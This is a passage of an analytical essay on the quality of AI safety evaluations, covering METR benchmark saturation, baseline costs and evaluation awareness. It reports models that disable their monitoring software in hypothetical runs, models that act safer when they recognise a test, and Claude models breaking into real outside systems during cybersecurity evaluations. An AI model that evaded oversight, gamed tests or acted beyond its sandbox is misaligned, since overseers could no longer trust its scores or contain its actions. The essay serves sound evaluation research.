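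The 15 polls drew 1,444 votes, or about 96 each, and a panel of 14 researchers answered most of the same questions privately. The text of CaML's *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?* discusses the answers on suffering, compassion and interpretability, but not the ones on benchmarks. On interpretability, 84% of the forum voters agreed that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from tools that examine their internal workings, while the panel was split almost evenly. Many of the forum voters would presumably doubt that moving money from evaluations to interpretability would solve the problem of deceptive models.

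The sample poorly represents alignment researchers in general. A commenter counted about five panel members who mainly study animal welfare or possible AI sentience.

### Evaluations that exist but prove little

Solanke's catalogue and the silent failures in Inspect Evals suggest that a field can have many evaluations but too few trustworthy ones.

*Lessons from a Chimp*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, makes a deeper criticism of research on scheming, comparing it with earlier attempts to find language in apes. According to Mayne's summary in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, the paper recommends that researchers include suitable control conditions, define what they are testing, and avoid relying on anecdotes or exaggerating their findings.

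Suppose an evaluation tells a model to reach its goal at any cost, and the model disables its monitoring software in 30 of 100 runs. The researcher then repeats the test without the words "at any cost". If the model still disables the software 28 times, the instruction made little difference and the behaviour is more worrying. If it does so once, the model was mostly following instructions. Without the second set of runs, the first result fits both explanations. With a harness, adding this control takes a small change to the prompt and another hour of computing, but somebody has to realise that the test needs it.

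According to Mayne, some researchers thought the paper described problems they had complained about for years, while others said privately that it missed the point. Mayne finds the recommendations hard to dispute and suspects that people disagree about how far they apply to the scheming research and how much quality matters.

According to Mayne, evaluations serve two purposes that need different evidence. The first is to show that a threat exists, for which one well-documented case may be enough. The second is to estimate how often the behaviour would occur in real use, so that funders and researchers can decide how much effort it deserves. A dramatic demonstration can be good evidence that a threat exists but a very poor guide to how often the behaviour would occur.

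Some people defend dramatic demonstrations because such demonstrations attract money and talent to AI safety. Mayne thinks they probably bring in more resources than they misdirect. But they can damage the field's credibility, and the new money tends to go to work on the demonstrated threat and is slow to move elsewhere. Poor evaluations also make it harder to tell whether a safety method works. An evaluation that takes almost no resources to build can therefore still do harm by sending other researchers after the wrong problem.

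### The "evals gap" two years later

In November 2024, Apollo Research predicted that the "evals gap", the shortage of tests that safety decisions depend on, would grow. METR's experience since then is a partial check on that forecast, at least for tests of AI's ability to do software and research work.

METR's tests depend on tasks that models cannot yet do reliably. Once a model passes nearly every task, the benchmark is saturated. The model's score can then show that it has reached a certain level, but not how far past that level it is.

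Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, and models could already complete many of them by the time of METR's *Progress Report* (2025), which covers September to November 2025. METR expanded the collection, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the new version as already nearly saturated. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the benchmark as having about 230 tasks, each typically attempted eight times, or about 1,840 runs per model.

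The shortage mattered in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Doing so with tests alone would have required more hard tasks. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

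By then METR had moved to Inspect, so it had a good harness and an experienced team but not enough hard tasks. METR builds evaluations, so it benefits when people think more are needed. But its public admission that its tests could not settle the question is more convincing than a general appeal for funding.

METR has since built harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. Time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, so a set of tasks can become too easy within a year of its release.

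METR also tested AI models on tasks that require judgement, including one in which the models designed new evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers found none of the designs useful. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that 88% of the behavioural evaluations built by its agent measured what they were supposed to, because an evaluation can measure its target correctly without being useful to an expert. If METR's result holds more widely, coding agents will add many working evaluations before they add many important ones.

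Even a task of the right difficulty may be a poor predictor of how well an agent does real work. On its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than most jobs, which involve other people and have no automatic score. Agents also did substantially worse when METR graded their work as a whole instead of by algorithm. Grading work as a whole usually takes an expert's time, whereas an automatic scorer costs almost nothing to rerun.

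### When a model recognises the test

Harder tasks help with tests of ability, but tests of tendency also have the problem of evaluation awareness. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations of a certain kind, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. It would then misbehave in only 2% of test runs. A much safer model that misbehaves 2% of the time everywhere, and never notices a test, would get the same score.

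Extra runs do not correct a biased result. With 100 runs, the result might be anywhere from zero to 5%. With 10,000, it will be very close to 2%, so the researcher will be more confident in the wrong answer. Cheap behavioural tests are especially vulnerable because their simulated tools and invented companies give the model more clues that it is being tested.

A model that recognises an obviously staged scenario may also behave worse than it otherwise would, playing the villain that the story seems to call for. A researcher who knows only that the model noticed the test therefore can't tell whether the score is too high or too low. CaML's polls asked whether most current evidence of misalignment is really this kind of role-playing.

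*Eval-related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts*, an experiment with about 32,000 runs on six models, suggests that discarding runs in which the model's written reasoning mentions being tested is unreliable. Whether a prompt looked like a test predicted changes in refusals more reliably than signs of awareness in the written reasoning did. The author is still asking other researchers for criticism, so the result is preliminary.

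Training can create a similar problem even if the model never recognises a test. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* criticises a company's account of running the same evaluations on many versions of a model during training and using the results to guide the training until most of them passed. The released model is then bound to do well on those tests. Good scores would be stronger evidence if the company had kept some evaluations out of the process. A harness makes repeated testing easy, so it could make good behavioural tests lose their value faster.

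Cotra (2026) likewise writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks in general. Cotra, who announced Open Philanthropy's call for agent benchmarks in 2023, writes that there are still no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to escape human control. Many people now want outside groups to verify companies' safety commitments, but Cotra worries that this is premature.

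Anthropic also acknowledges the problem in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, in a section on limitations headed "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". Anthropic argues in the report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

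Anthropic has Petri, Bloom and as much computing power as it needs for behavioural tests, so a lack of cheap evaluations cannot explain this weakness. The review also makes better tests more urgent, because if limited ability is the main reason for thinking today's models are safe, that reason will weaken as the models improve.

### Why easy evaluations do not fill the gap

If the trouble with easy evaluations were random error, a large number of them would help, because the errors would tend to cancel out. But tests that share a weakness tend to be wrong in the same direction. If *n* tests share an error of *b* percentage points and each also has a random error of typical size *s*, the typical error of their average is

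**√(b² + s²/n)**

In the example of the model that recognises tests, the shared error is eight points. Suppose each test also has a random error of four points. One test is then off by about 8.9 points, and the average of 20 tests by about 8.0. A single, more realistic test with a shared error of only two points would be off by about 4.5. A first realistic test is therefore much more useful than a twenty-first easy one, which would barely reduce the error. A critic who complains about the easy tests and an evaluator who asks for more funding could both be right.

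A free harness mostly lowers the cost of the easy kind of evaluation. For the hard kind, human baselines can cost more as models improve. The most informative tasks are those a model passes only some of the time, and for the best public models these now take a skilled person about 27 hours. If a team wants three people to attempt each of 30 such tasks, they will need 2,430 hours, which costs $145,800 at $60 an hour. The $11,300 that Inspect saved in the earlier example is about 8% of the cost of these baselines alone. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, equally informative tasks will take people ten times as long a year from now, and the baselines will cost nearly $1.5 million. A team could estimate the times instead, as METR does for some tasks, but would lose some accuracy.

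Safe isolation also gets harder as agents improve. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations, all built by the same partner. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it online. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed some of the runs with internet access, and it later searched about 481 million. A harness can supply a sandbox, but somebody still has to check that it is closed, and a mistake may take a lot of work to investigate.

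Harnesses also cannot give evaluators access to a developer's internal evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review, though it made no redactions. METR had much closer access to the evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR was able to disclose how far its conclusions depended on the missing evidence, so readers at least know that they cannot fully check those conclusions.
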